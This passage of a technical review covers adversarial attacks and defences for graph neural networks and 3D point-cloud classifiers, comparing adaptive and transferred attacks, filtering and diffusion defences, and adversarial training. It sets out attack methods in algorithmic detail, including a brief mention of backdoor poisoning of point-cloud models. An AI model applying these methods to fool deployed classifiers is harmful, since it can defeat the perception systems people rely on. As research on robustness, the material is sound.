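where $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a network that ignores the links, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the defended model becomes no better than that network. Beyond $b_0$, the defender would be better off discarding the links. They scaled the area so that 0% matches the network without links and 100% means perfect accuracy at every budget. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve, since nearly every target falls eventually.

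Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The 40% refers to the area, not to points of accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. For whole graphs, the transferred attacks were already the strongest of several, so the tests in the original papers were probably weaker still.

In the attacks on whole graphs, almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

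If anything, the comparison favoured the defences. The researchers tuned most of them, and the GCN, to improve robustness without lowering accuracy on clean graphs. Other researchers had spent years developing attacks on GCNs, so the GCN's measured robustness is probably close to its true robustness, while better attacks on the defences may still be found.

In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack transferred from another. Some transferred attacks were still strong, especially those designed for ProGNN, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Failing the test shows that a defence is weak, but passing is little evidence that it is robust. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the test if the graphs made specifically for it had been left out.

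### A larger benchmark with less informed attackers

Four years later, Ngo and colleagues tested nine defences in a benchmark where neither side knows the other's method, a setting they consider more realistic. The attacker has the graph and the training labels and attacks a surrogate model. They compared six published attacks with a naive one on six graphs, allowing between one and five link changes per target. This took more than 453,000 training runs, about three quarters of which were used to choose each model's settings. Many earlier studies had used fixed settings, but for one combination of attack and model, tuning the model changed the misclassification rate by about 15 points on average.

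The table shows how often the models misclassified a target after one link had changed, with no retraining. The figures are percentages averaged over the seven attacks. RUNG is a newer defence that down-weights or removes links between nodes with very different features. Squirrel and Chameleon are graphs of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
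|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN without defence | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GNNGuard | **7.4** | **3.9** | **3.8** | 31.4 | **0.0** |

GNNGuard was clearly the best defence on the three citation graphs. After one change to the graph, it misclassified 5.0% of targets on average, or 5.9% when it was retrained on the altered graph. After five changes, the average with and without retraining rose to 17.6%. RGCN was no better than an undefended GCN on Cora and PubMed, even though none of these attacks took the defence into account.

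The naive attack, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate model. It adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total of feature values. It was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation graphs, but against defended models it did the most damage in 19 of 45 comparisons without retraining and in 18 of 45 with retraining.

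GRAND was especially vulnerable to the naive attack, which made it misclassify 34.1% of targets on Cora with one change, while no other attack exceeded 14.4%. Ngo and colleagues rank GRAND as the second-best defence on these graphs, but that ranking depends on averaging over attacks. Judged by the worst attack, GRAND was no safer than an undefended GCN on Cora after one change (34.1% compared with 32.1%), and it was clearly worse on Citeseer (45.5% compared with 34.5%). GRAND's average misclassification rate was low largely because the elaborate attacks had been optimised for a different model and transferred badly.

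### Well-connected targets and large graphs

Most earlier studies followed Nettack in choosing targets by how confidently the model classified them. Ngo and colleagues added 20 nodes to each set of 50 targets, ten from among the best connected and ten from among the least connected. Well-connected nodes were hard to flip even without a defence, with misclassification rates between 5% and 28%. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks flipped 88% of nodes with one link, 61% with five and 6% with 14. Including the added targets lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the strength of the attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

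But they allowed at most five changes per target, however many links it had. When Mujkanovic and colleagues made the budget proportional to the target's number of links, well-connected nodes were no safer than others. The share of nodes flipped was about the same for nodes with one link after one change as for nodes with five links after five changes. So a well-connected node takes more changes to attack, which protects it only if the attacker can't make that many.

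Neither study provides much evidence about large graphs. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks could run within the available memory and the 120-hour limit. Ngo and colleagues tested these three only on two undefended models. The most effective was the attack by Li and colleagues that uses only the part of the graph around the target. It flipped a GCN's predictions for 36.7% of targets with one change and 58.7% with five.

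### Graphs without homophily

GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading. By the filter's measure, the linked pages were so dissimilar that it deleted every link in the graph. The classifier then used only each page's own features, so no change to the links could affect it. This is an extreme case of what Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call over-robustness. The misclassification rate also doesn't reflect any harm the filter may have done, because Ngo and colleagues chose only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

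In the tests with retraining on Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified exactly 35.73% of the targets under four of the seven attacks, whether the attacks changed one link or five. This suggests that the changed links had little to do with the errors.

Cui and colleagues propose that similarity filters suit only some graphs because attacks tend to reverse the usual pattern of links. Attacks tend to join dissimilar nodes in a graph with homophily and similar nodes in a graph without it. In a graph without homophily, a filter like GNNGuard's would therefore delete genuine links and keep the attacker's. Their model, GJDNet, assumes neither pattern. It divides each node's features among several subspaces and averages over neighbours separately in each, so a false neighbour affects only part of the node's representation. They report that it is robust on both kinds of graph.

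RUNG had the lowest misclassification rates on these graphs apart from GNNGuard's rate of zero, but only when the attack came after training. Retraining RUNG on the altered graph raised its rate after one change from 1.7% to 13.6% on Squirrel and from 1.3% to 12.3% on Chameleon.

### Why GNNGuard ranks so differently

GNNGuard is the best defence in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, but it isn't one of the two that kept an advantage in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from what the attacker knew. An attack computed on a plain GCN tends to link dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those links, so much of the attack has no effect. The adaptive attacks linked nodes with very similar features. They also deleted more genuine links than attacks on most other models did, and GNNGuard can't restore deleted links.

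Ngo and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the defence mattered by running PR-BCD directly on two defended models, ElasticGNN and RGCN. It made little difference. With one change on Cora, ElasticGNN, which tolerates large differences between neighbours, misclassified 24.8% of targets under the direct attack and 24.7% under the transferred one. But they didn't run this check on GNNGuard, and they didn't adapt the direct attack to either defence's mechanism, which they state was outside the scope of their study. Their GNNGuard figures therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defence is there. GNNGuard's code is public, and a defender could rely on those figures only by keeping its use secret.

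A smaller experiment by Mujkanovic and colleagues shows the same reversal. They built Cosine-GCN, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes much as Jaccard-GCN does, and tested it on a citation graph of 169,000 papers. Cosine-GCN gave some protection against an attack transferred from an undefended GCN, but it did slightly worse than that GCN when they ran the PR-BCD attack on it directly.

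## Adding and shifting points to fool an object classifier

Unlike links in a graph, points can move by any amount, so attackers of point-cloud classifiers can again follow gradients in small steps. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) was the first extensive study of such attacks. It targeted PointNet, whose designers had expected it to be robust.

Attacks designed for images cannot be applied directly to point clouds. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness without moving it, but a point has only a position, so changing it means moving it. An image also has a fixed number of pixels, whereas an attacker can add points anywhere in space, which makes the search space enormous. Distance measures such as $L_2$ don't work for added points, because an added point has no original counterpart to subtract.

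Xiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each ModelNet40 object and scaled the cloud to fit in a ball of radius 1. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each object as each of the other nine classes. This gave 2,250 targeted attacks for each type of attack.

### Shifting points

If the attacker only moves points, every point keeps its counterpart and the Carlini-Wagner attack works almost unchanged:

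$$\min_{x'}\; g(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x')$$

Here $g$ is the attack loss and $D$ is the $L_2$ distance between the two clouds. The weight $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the attack loss. Xiang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ with ten rounds of binary search and kept the smallest change that worked.

All 2,250 attacks succeeded. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by less than 0.03. Xiang and colleagues, judging from pictures, called the changes nearly indistinguishable.

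### Adding points

Suppose three points give one of PointNet's features the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. PointNet keeps only the maximum, 0.9. Adding a point with the value 1.3 raises the maximum to 1.3. Deleting the first point instead lowers it to 0.7, while deleting the third leaves it unchanged. In this basic design, adding points can only raise the maxima, deleting points can only lower them, and shifting points can do either.

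Xiang and colleagues added points with a method they called initialise-and-shift. The attacker places copies of existing points exactly on top of the originals, which changes neither the shape nor PointNet's output, and then moves the copies by gradient steps. The attacker can discard copies that barely move, because they leave the shape as it was.

The copies start at critical points, the ones that supply PointNet's maxima, because changes there are more likely to affect the prediction. Gradients are also more useful there. Moving a copy of a non-critical point slightly usually leaves every maximum the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

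### Hausdorff and Chamfer distance

For these attacks, $D$ has to compare clouds of different sizes. Xiang and colleagues used two measures that match each point $y$ of the altered cloud $S'$ with the nearest point $x$ of the original cloud $S$:

$$D_H=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2,\qquad D_C=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2$$

The Hausdorff distance $D_H$ is the largest of these squared distances, and the Chamfer distance $D_C$ is their average. Suppose one point in a 100-point cloud ends up 0.5 from its nearest original point, and the rest do not move. The Hausdorff distance is then $0.5^2=0.25$, and the Chamfer distance is $0.25/100=0.0025$. The table compares this with other changes to the same cloud.

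| Change | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| One point ends 0.5 away | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 points end 0.05 away | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 points end 0.5 away | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 points disappear | 0 | 0 |

One stray point can give the same Chamfer distance as a slight shift of the whole cloud, and the Hausdorff distance can be the same for one stray point as for a hundred. Both distances are zero if points are only deleted, because every remaining point still lies exactly on an original one. Later researchers often also measure from each original point to the nearest altered one, which detects missing regions. Some papers square the distances and others don't, so their figures are often not comparable.

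Neither measure accounts for how neighbouring points lie relative to each other. Raising every point on a table top by 0.02 gives the same scores as raising half of them and lowering the other half by that distance, though only the second change makes the surface rough.

Adding points succeeded every time with either measure, but the results differed as expected from the formulas. Under the Hausdorff penalty, the attack added 88 points on average, none more than 0.18 from the object. Under the Chamfer penalty, it added only 51 on average, but some were as far away as 0.42.

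### Adding balls and small airplanes

Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact shapes, which people might accept as separate objects. They didn't explain how an attacker would place scattered points in the real world, but they suggested that small drones could hover around an object.

To find good places for ball-like clusters, the attacker takes eight objects of the target class and selects the 32 critical points of each that supply the most maxima. A standard algorithm groups these 256 points by how densely they lie, and the attacker keeps the largest groups as starting positions, with 32 points in each. Gradient steps then minimise

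$$g(x')+\lambda\sum_{i}\big(D_{\text{far}}(S_i)+\mu\,D_C(S_0,S_i)\big)$$

where $S_0$ is the original object and $S_i$ is an added cluster. $D_{\text{far}}$ is the largest distance between two points of the cluster, so this term keeps the cluster small, while the Chamfer term pulls it towards the object. For the other version, the attacker starts with 64 points from a model airplane, shrunk to three tenths of its size, and penalises changes to its shape instead of its width.

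The table gives the success rates in per cent. The hardest pair is the original and target class for which the attack succeeded least often.

| Shapes added | Clusters | Clusters, hardest pair | Average cluster width | Airplanes | Airplanes, hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8 | 4 | 0.54 | 54.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 64 | 0.31 | 93.8 | 20 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 80 | 0.18 | 97.3 | 56 |

A single cluster has to be over a quarter as wide as the ball that holds the whole object, and it still fails about a fifth of the time. The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, but clusters reached that level only when three were used, and the airplanes never did.

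### Attacking other models

The altered clouds usually failed to fool models other than the one they were made for. Xiang and colleagues tried them on PointNet++, which applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods first; on DGCNN, which computes features from links between nearby points; and on a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the shifted clouds fooled these models 3.9%, 1.9% and 5.5% of the time, respectively. Clouds with three added clusters succeeded more often, at 8.9%, 16.9% and 48.3%.

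Xiang and colleagues thought that some property of three-dimensional models might explain this. The attack itself is another likely reason. Its loss drops to zero as soon as the target class leads, and after that only the distance penalty matters, so the result stays close to the boundary between two classes. Another model can classify it correctly if its boundary is only slightly different.

Different models share some weak spots. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, ranked the points of each cloud by how strongly a small move along the surface would affect the model. The top 30% for one model overlapped with the top 30% for another by 75.8% on average, compared with 30% for random choices. Their black-box attack uses this overlap by ranking the points on a surrogate DGCNN. It then moves one point at a time, in one direction or the opposite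 one, and keeps the move if the target model's probability for the correct class falls. The attack fooled PointNet++ 95.8% of the time with 417 queries on average. An older method that picks directions at random needed 684 queries for a 94.9% success rate.

### Moving fewer points

The $L_2$ penalty spreads changes over nearly the whole cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, instead looked for the fewest points an attacker has to move. They gave each point $p_i$ a switch $a_i$ and a shift $e_i$, moving it to $p_i+a_ie_i$, and penalized the sum of the switches. During the search, each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, much like the link probabilities in attacks on graphs.

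The attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of objects while moving an average of 36 of the 1,024 points. Kim and colleagues also tested their own version of an older attack by Xiang and colleagues, which moved 967 points and succeeded 85.9% of the time. Their version was probably weaker than the original, which succeeded every time in its own test even though it had to produce one particular wrong class.

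The search started from random points, but about half of its final choices were critical points, and 80% were critical or close to a critical point. DGCNN, which doesn't reduce the cloud to a single set of maxima in its first step, was harder to fool. Kim and colleagues' attack on it succeeded for only 62.2% of objects and had to move 107 points.

### Deleting points

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists dropping points as a third basic kind of attack, alongside adding and shifting them. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack removes critical points until the classifier changes its answer. It has to keep removing them because the point with the next-largest value replaces each critical point it removes. Zheng and colleagues instead compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each point contributes to the correct classification, and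 delete the points that contribute most. This method also works on models that have no critical points.

A saliency map made for deleting points is a poor guide to shifting them. Huang and colleagues point out that deleting a point is like moving it a long way, while choosing points to shift requires knowing the effect of a tiny move. When they used Zheng and colleagues' deletion map to rank points in their own black-box attack, the attack needed 988 queries on PointNet++ instead of 417.

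Deleting points leaves no stray ones behind, but it may change the object's correct label. A chair without any points on its back looks like a stool, and ModelNet40 has separate classes for chairs and stools. Xiang and colleagues ruled out deletion because the remaining points might no longer cover the object.

### Keeping the surface smooth

Changes to an adversarial point cloud can be visible, since a bottle with three balls floating beside it is still a bottle. But most later researchers treat visibility as the main problem, because the early attacks left stray points that people notice and a defender can remove. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that the patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but a point cloud has no texture or shading to hide it. People judge the cloud's shape mainly from depth and outline, where a stray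 point shows up as a spike.

Tsai and colleagues added a penalty on the average distance between each point and its nearest neighbours to discourage stray points. But points on a bumpy surface can still be close together, and Wen and colleagues found the results visibly rugged.

Their own attack, GeoA³, therefore compares how curved the surface is before and after. For a point $p$ with $k=16$ nearest neighbours $q$, they compute

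$$\kappa(p)=\frac1k\sum_{q}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

where $n_p$ is the direction at right angles to the surface. On a flat table top, all the neighbours lie in the plane of the surface, so $\kappa$ is 0. Lifting a point 0.05 above neighbours that are 0.05 away raises it to about 0.71. The penalty is the squared difference between an altered point's $\kappa$ and that of the nearest original point, averaged over the cloud. A sharp edge can therefore stay sharp, but a flat area has to stay flat. GeoA³ adds this penalty to the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances.

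Huang and colleagues built the constraint into the steps themselves. Their attack, SI-Adv, estimates the plane that touches the surface at each point and removes the part of the gradient that points out of it:

$$g_{\text{slide}}=g-\langle g,n_p\rangle\,n_p$$

On a horizontal table top, for example, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0), so the point slides along the table. This removes most of the gradient's magnitude, but the attack still fooled PointNet on 99.8% of objects. It works less well where the surface curves sharply, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. On a bottle's neck with a radius of 0.1, a point that slides sideways by 0.05 ends up 0.012 off the surface.

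Sliding points mostly changes which points represent the object, not its shape, so a fresh scan should undo much of the attack. To change the shape itself, Wen and colleagues made a version of GeoA³ that moves points in or out of the surface. They reconstructed a surface from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it. Only 19.7% of the new clouds fooled PointNet, and 8.2% fooled DGCNN. They then 3D-printed and scanned 15 objects that had passed this test, and 11 still fooled PointNet.

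### Hiding changes in complex regions

In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) did not try to keep the surface exactly as it was. Their stated intuition was that people know a table top should be flat but have no firm idea of the exact shape of a plant's leaves, so changes to the leaves should be harder to spot.

Their attack, HiT-ADV, scores each point by its saliency and by how much the curvature varies around it, and takes the highest-scoring points as centres. It then moves every point $p$ by a weighted average of the shifts $\delta_i$ at the centres $c_i$:

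$$p'=p+\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\|c_i-p\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

Nearby points get similar weights and so move together, which prevents spikes. But the division makes the weights add up to one at every point, so even a point far from every centre moves. To make the attack work on printed objects, Lou and colleagues also resample the cloud before each step and turn, scale or shift it in the way that most weakens the attack, so any remaining effect has to come from the object's shape.

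*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubAttack, which aims to fool the classifier while keeping the altered cloud as close as possible to the original. The attack splits the cloud into four random parts. At each step, it tries every combination of parts and moves the points in the one that best balances fooling the classifier against staying close to the original. Points with larger gradients move further.

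### Changing the topology

In *Topo-ADV*, published in April 2026, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely partly on an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Their attack measures these features with persistent homology, which treats each point as the centre of a growing ball. As the balls meet, separate pieces merge, and loops and cavities appear and later fill in. The method records the ball size at which each feature appears and disappears. Features that last longer are more informative about the object, so they count for more.

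Topo-ADV combines three goals in one loss: a wrong answer, a changed topology and a surface close to the original. The topology term first shortens the life of the strongest topological features and later encourages new ones. After each gradient step, the attack removes any movement out of the surface, as SI-Adv does, and limits how far each point can move from its starting position. On ModelNet40, it fooled PointNet on 99.86% of objects and DGCNN on all of them. It also succeeded every time on two other datasets, one of which contains scans of real objects.

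The topology goal doesn't seem to contribute much to this success. The attack fooled PointNet on 99.19% of objects when its only goal was a wrong answer, 99.09% when the topology goal was added, and 99.86% with all three goals. The limit on movement was also loose, at 0.55 per point. Nampoothiry and colleagues describe the attack as effective under small budgets, but the only other limits they tested were larger, at 0.75 and 1.0.

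### Which attack changes the cloud least?

The answer depends on the measure. The table shows results for PointNet on ModelNet40, where every attack listed succeeded at least 99% of the time. The two distances come from Chen, Li and colleagues, and the last two columns come from Nampoothiry and colleagues. The curvature score measures how much the local variation in curvature changed, and the uniformity score measures how unevenly the points are spaced. Lower is better in every column.

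| Attack | Chamfer ($10^{-4}$) | Hausdorff ($10^{-2}$) | Curvature | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting (Xiang and colleagues) | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.95 | 0.2965 |
| GeoA³ | 6.55 | **0.56** | 1.71 | 0.2919 |
| SI-Adv | 3.72 | 2.57 | 1.46 | 0.3059 |
| HiT-ADV | 44.67 | 3.97 | **0.47** | 0.2883 |
| SubAttack | **0.81** | 0.72 | – | – |
| Topo-ADV | – | – | 1.23 | **0.0121** |

The attacks tend to score best on the properties their designers set out to preserve. HiT-ADV, for example, has the smallest change in curvature but by far the largest Chamfer distance. GeoA³ is an exception because it includes a curvature penalty but did not score well on curvature, although the penalty and the score measure slightly different things.

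Topo-ADV's uniformity score is about 24 times lower than the next best, which is hard to interpret. Other attacks that move points in very different ways all score about 0.3, so an unaltered cloud might well score about the same. If so, either Topo-ADV makes the spacing more even than in the original, or the scores are on different scales. The tables don't include a score for unaltered clouds, which would settle this. On DGCNN, Topo-ADV's curvature score is much worse than HiT-ADV's, at 2.85 compared with 0.19.

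### Whether people notice

Nampoothiry and colleagues call their changes imperceptible based on these scores and on pictures. Others have done the same, and later researchers have often disagreed. Wen and colleagues called the shifts by Xiang and colleagues easy to see. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) then described GeoA³'s results as "easily noticeable by humans", and Chen, Li and colleagues said HiT-ADV's deformations remain visible. All three groups of critics relied at least partly on their own reading of pictures.

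Wen and colleagues showed 128 online participants an original cloud next to two altered versions, one made by GeoA³ and one by the attack of Xiang and colleagues, and asked which looked more like the original. Participants chose GeoA³'s version in 82% of 1,500 trials. This shows that GeoA³'s changes are less obvious than the other attack's, but not that people would miss them, because participants knew that both versions were altered and never had to pick out an altered cloud from among untouched ones.

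Backdoor research has come closer to such a test. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model errs whenever a certain pattern appears. For *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), 20 people rated a mixture of clean and poisoned clouds from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to have been modified. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) repeated this with 20 computer-science students or graduates, who had a clean cloud for reference in every group. That makes changes easier to spot than they would be in practice, where nobody has the original.

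None of these studies asked people what the object was, although doing so would show whether the correct label had stayed the same. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a study of a physical attack, asked a similar question: whether traffic cones shown in computer images were valid cones. The 105 participants generally found the adversarial cone at least as innocent-looking as the normal one.

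## Point-cloud defences: cleaning the input and training on attacks

Many early attacks on point clouds leave stray points off the object's surface, so the first defences deleted such points before classifying the cloud. The usual method, statistical outlier removal, measures how isolated each point is by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)}\|x_i-x_j\|_2$$

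The filter keeps point $x_i$ only if $d_i<\bar d+\alpha\sigma$, where $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances $d_i$ over the whole cloud. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter.

Suppose that in a cloud of ten points, nine each have an average distance of 0.04 and one stray point has 0.14. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.03, so with $\alpha=1.1$ the limit is 0.083 and the filter deletes the stray point. If five of the ten points have a distance of 0.14, the mean rises to 0.09, the standard deviation to 0.05 and the limit to 0.145, so the filter keeps every point. The filter catches a few stray points but can miss widespread roughening of the surface.

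Liu, Yu and Su (2019) reported the first results for these defences in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They attacked PointNet on 16 easily distinguished classes of object, and their strongest attack made it misclassify 74.2% of the objects. Adversarial training reduced this to 37.1%, and outlier removal reduced it to 16.2%. They concluded that point-cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers, but their attacks used only the classifier's gradient and did not account for outlier removal.

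*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds an upsampling network after outlier removal, which turns the remaining points into a denser, more even cloud along the surface. On PointNet, DUP-Net undid 83.8% of the attacks that shift points but only 9.0% of those that delete 200 points. Zhou and colleagues saw outlier removal's lack of a derivative as an advantage, since a white-box attacker needs gradients. Work on images had already shown that such obfuscated gradients give little protection.

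### Attacking through the filter

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, got around the missing derivative by treating the filter as a mask. Because outlier removal does not move the points it keeps, the attacker can run the filter at each step, note which points survive, and compute gradients for those points through the upsampler and the classifier. The attacker then runs the filter again on the altered cloud.

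The table gives accuracies in per cent on ModelNet40 under Carlini-Wagner attacks. The last column is the average $L_2$ distance between the original and altered clouds.

| Attack computed on | PointNet alone | PointNet with upsampling | DUP-Net | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampling | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
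| DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | **0.0** | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's 84.5% therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The defence did force the attacker to move the points about twice as far. If the movement is spread evenly over 1,024 points, a distance of 1.62 moves each point by about 0.05, in a cloud whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with much smaller movements, using 200 steps and a limit of 0.01 per point.

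Sun, Koenig and colleagues also attacked GvG-PointNet++, a network designed to detect damaged parts of a cloud. From each local region, the network predicts where the centre of the whole object lies, and it discards the region's features if the prediction is too far off. The original test attacked only the classification loss, so the discarding step blocked part of the gradient. One adaptive attack raises the classification loss while keeping the centre predictions accurate, so that the network keeps the damaged features. Another makes the centre predictions inaccurate, so that the network discards too many features to recognise the object.

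With a budget of 0.05 per point, GvG-PointNet++ classified 5.4% of objects correctly under the original kind of attack and none when the attacker disrupted the centre predictions. The difference was larger under an $L_2$ limit of 0.16, with 16.9% accuracy under the original kind of attack and 4.1% under the second. The paper reports success rates of 100% against both defences, but GvG-PointNet++ kept 17.9% accuracy at the smallest budget, 0.01 per point.

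### Rebuilding the surface

Later defences tried to restore the object's surface. *IF-Defense* (2020) first removes outliers and then passes the remaining points to a neural network that predicts whether any given position in space lies inside the object. The boundary between inside and outside is the estimated surface. One version builds a mesh of this surface and samples new points from it, but thin parts such as chair legs can disappear. The other keeps the points and pulls them towards the surface. As Naderi and Bajić explain, it also pushes each point away from its nearest neighbours so that they spread out evenly.

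This works only if the network can reconstruct the object. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, tested IF-Defense on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects with noise and missing parts. Without any attack, the defence lowered PointNet's accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%.

Diffusion models offer another way to clean a cloud. They learn to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, first add noise to the attacked cloud $x_a$:

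$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. The noise should mask the attacker's small shifts but preserve the overall shape. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. PointDP uses 10 of the model's 200 noise steps.

Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the object. In *Ada3Diff* (2022), purification with a fixed amount of noise gave 89.1% accuracy on clean clouds with 10 steps and 86.4% with 20. Ada3Diff instead chooses the amount of noise for each cloud by estimating how distorted it is, which gave 88.4% accuracy on clean clouds in the 20-step setting.

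PointDP's diffusion model also relies on a short code that summarises the object's shape, and it computes this code from the attacked cloud. Sun, Nie and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack that pushes the code as far as possible from that of the clean cloud. They ran a second adaptive attack that traces gradients back through the noise removal. Both attacks are slow to compute, so the team used only 128 clouds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) tests PointDP with the first kind of attack.

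PointDP's main reported result is an average accuracy of 75.9% under attack across six classifiers, 12.6% better than IF-Defense. But the attacks appear to have targeted the classifiers without PointDP. If so, the result shows that diffusion can remove perturbations that weren't designed to survive it, and is little evidence of how PointDP would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

### Why max-pooling hinders adversarial training

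Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so an attacker has no separate cleaning step to get around. Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained PointNet on seven-step PGD attacks and tested it on 200-step ones. Both attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 per point, on coordinates from −1 to 1. PointNet classified only 16.1% of the attacked objects correctly.

They traced much of the problem to max-pooling. During training, only the point that supplies a feature's maximum receives a gradient, so in a cloud of 1,024 points the network learns nothing about that feature from the other 1,023. Median pooling is worse, although medians usually resist outliers. PGD needs many more steps to raise the network's loss, so seven steps produce weak attacks to train on. Summing gives every point a gradient but also the same weight, which makes it harder to tell objects apart.

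Sorting avoids these problems. It lists each feature's values from largest to smallest, so the order in which the points arrived no longer matters, and the network can learn how much weight to give each rank. For three points, weights of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce max-pooling, and equal weights reproduce the sum. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, feature values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.77, and every point gets a share of the gradient. An existing method called FSPool learns such weights. DeepSym, which Sun, Koenig and colleagues designed, replaces the weighted sum with a small network of five layers:

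$$g_j=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{sort}(F_{1j},\dots,F_{nj})\big)$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at point $i$ after a learned transformation, and all features share the same small network. The table shows PointNet's accuracy, in per cent, after adversarial training with each kind of pooling.

| Pooling | No attack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 |
| Maximum | 80.5 | 16.1 |
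| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 |
| FSPool | 82.8 | 29.8 |
| DeepSym | 82.7 | **33.6** |

Training on stronger attacks, with 20 PGD steps instead of seven, raised DeepSym's accuracy to 47.0% at the same budget of 0.05. PointNet with max-pooling reached 18.5% with the same training.

Unlike the figures for DUP-Net and PointDP, the 47.0% comes from a test in which the attacker had full access to the defended model and computed gradients through all of it. To check for obfuscated gradients, Sun, Koenig and colleagues also ran three attacks that only query the model, with 2,000 queries per object. These did less damage than PGD, as expected if the gradients are not obfuscated.

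Two members of that team later became less confident about adversarial training in general. They and others, including Nie, reported in the PointDP paper that the design of point-cloud models obfuscates gradients during standard adversarial training. Black-box attacks lowered the accuracy of such models to about 10%. It is unclear whether DeepSym shares this problem, so its 47.0% is best read as an upper bound.

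### An attack on the underlying shape

*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Adv, an attack designed to work against unseen defences. It represents an object by spheres that together fill it. One network turns the cloud into 128 spheres, each with a centre, a radius and some extra features, and another places eight points per sphere to rebuild a cloud of 1,024 points. The attacker changes the spheres instead of the points. Each step drops the changes to a random half of the spheres, so the attack can't depend on just a few of them.

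Changing a sphere moves a whole patch of surface, which leaves fewer stray points for a filter to find. A method that reconstructs the surface may also reproduce the altered shape instead of the original.

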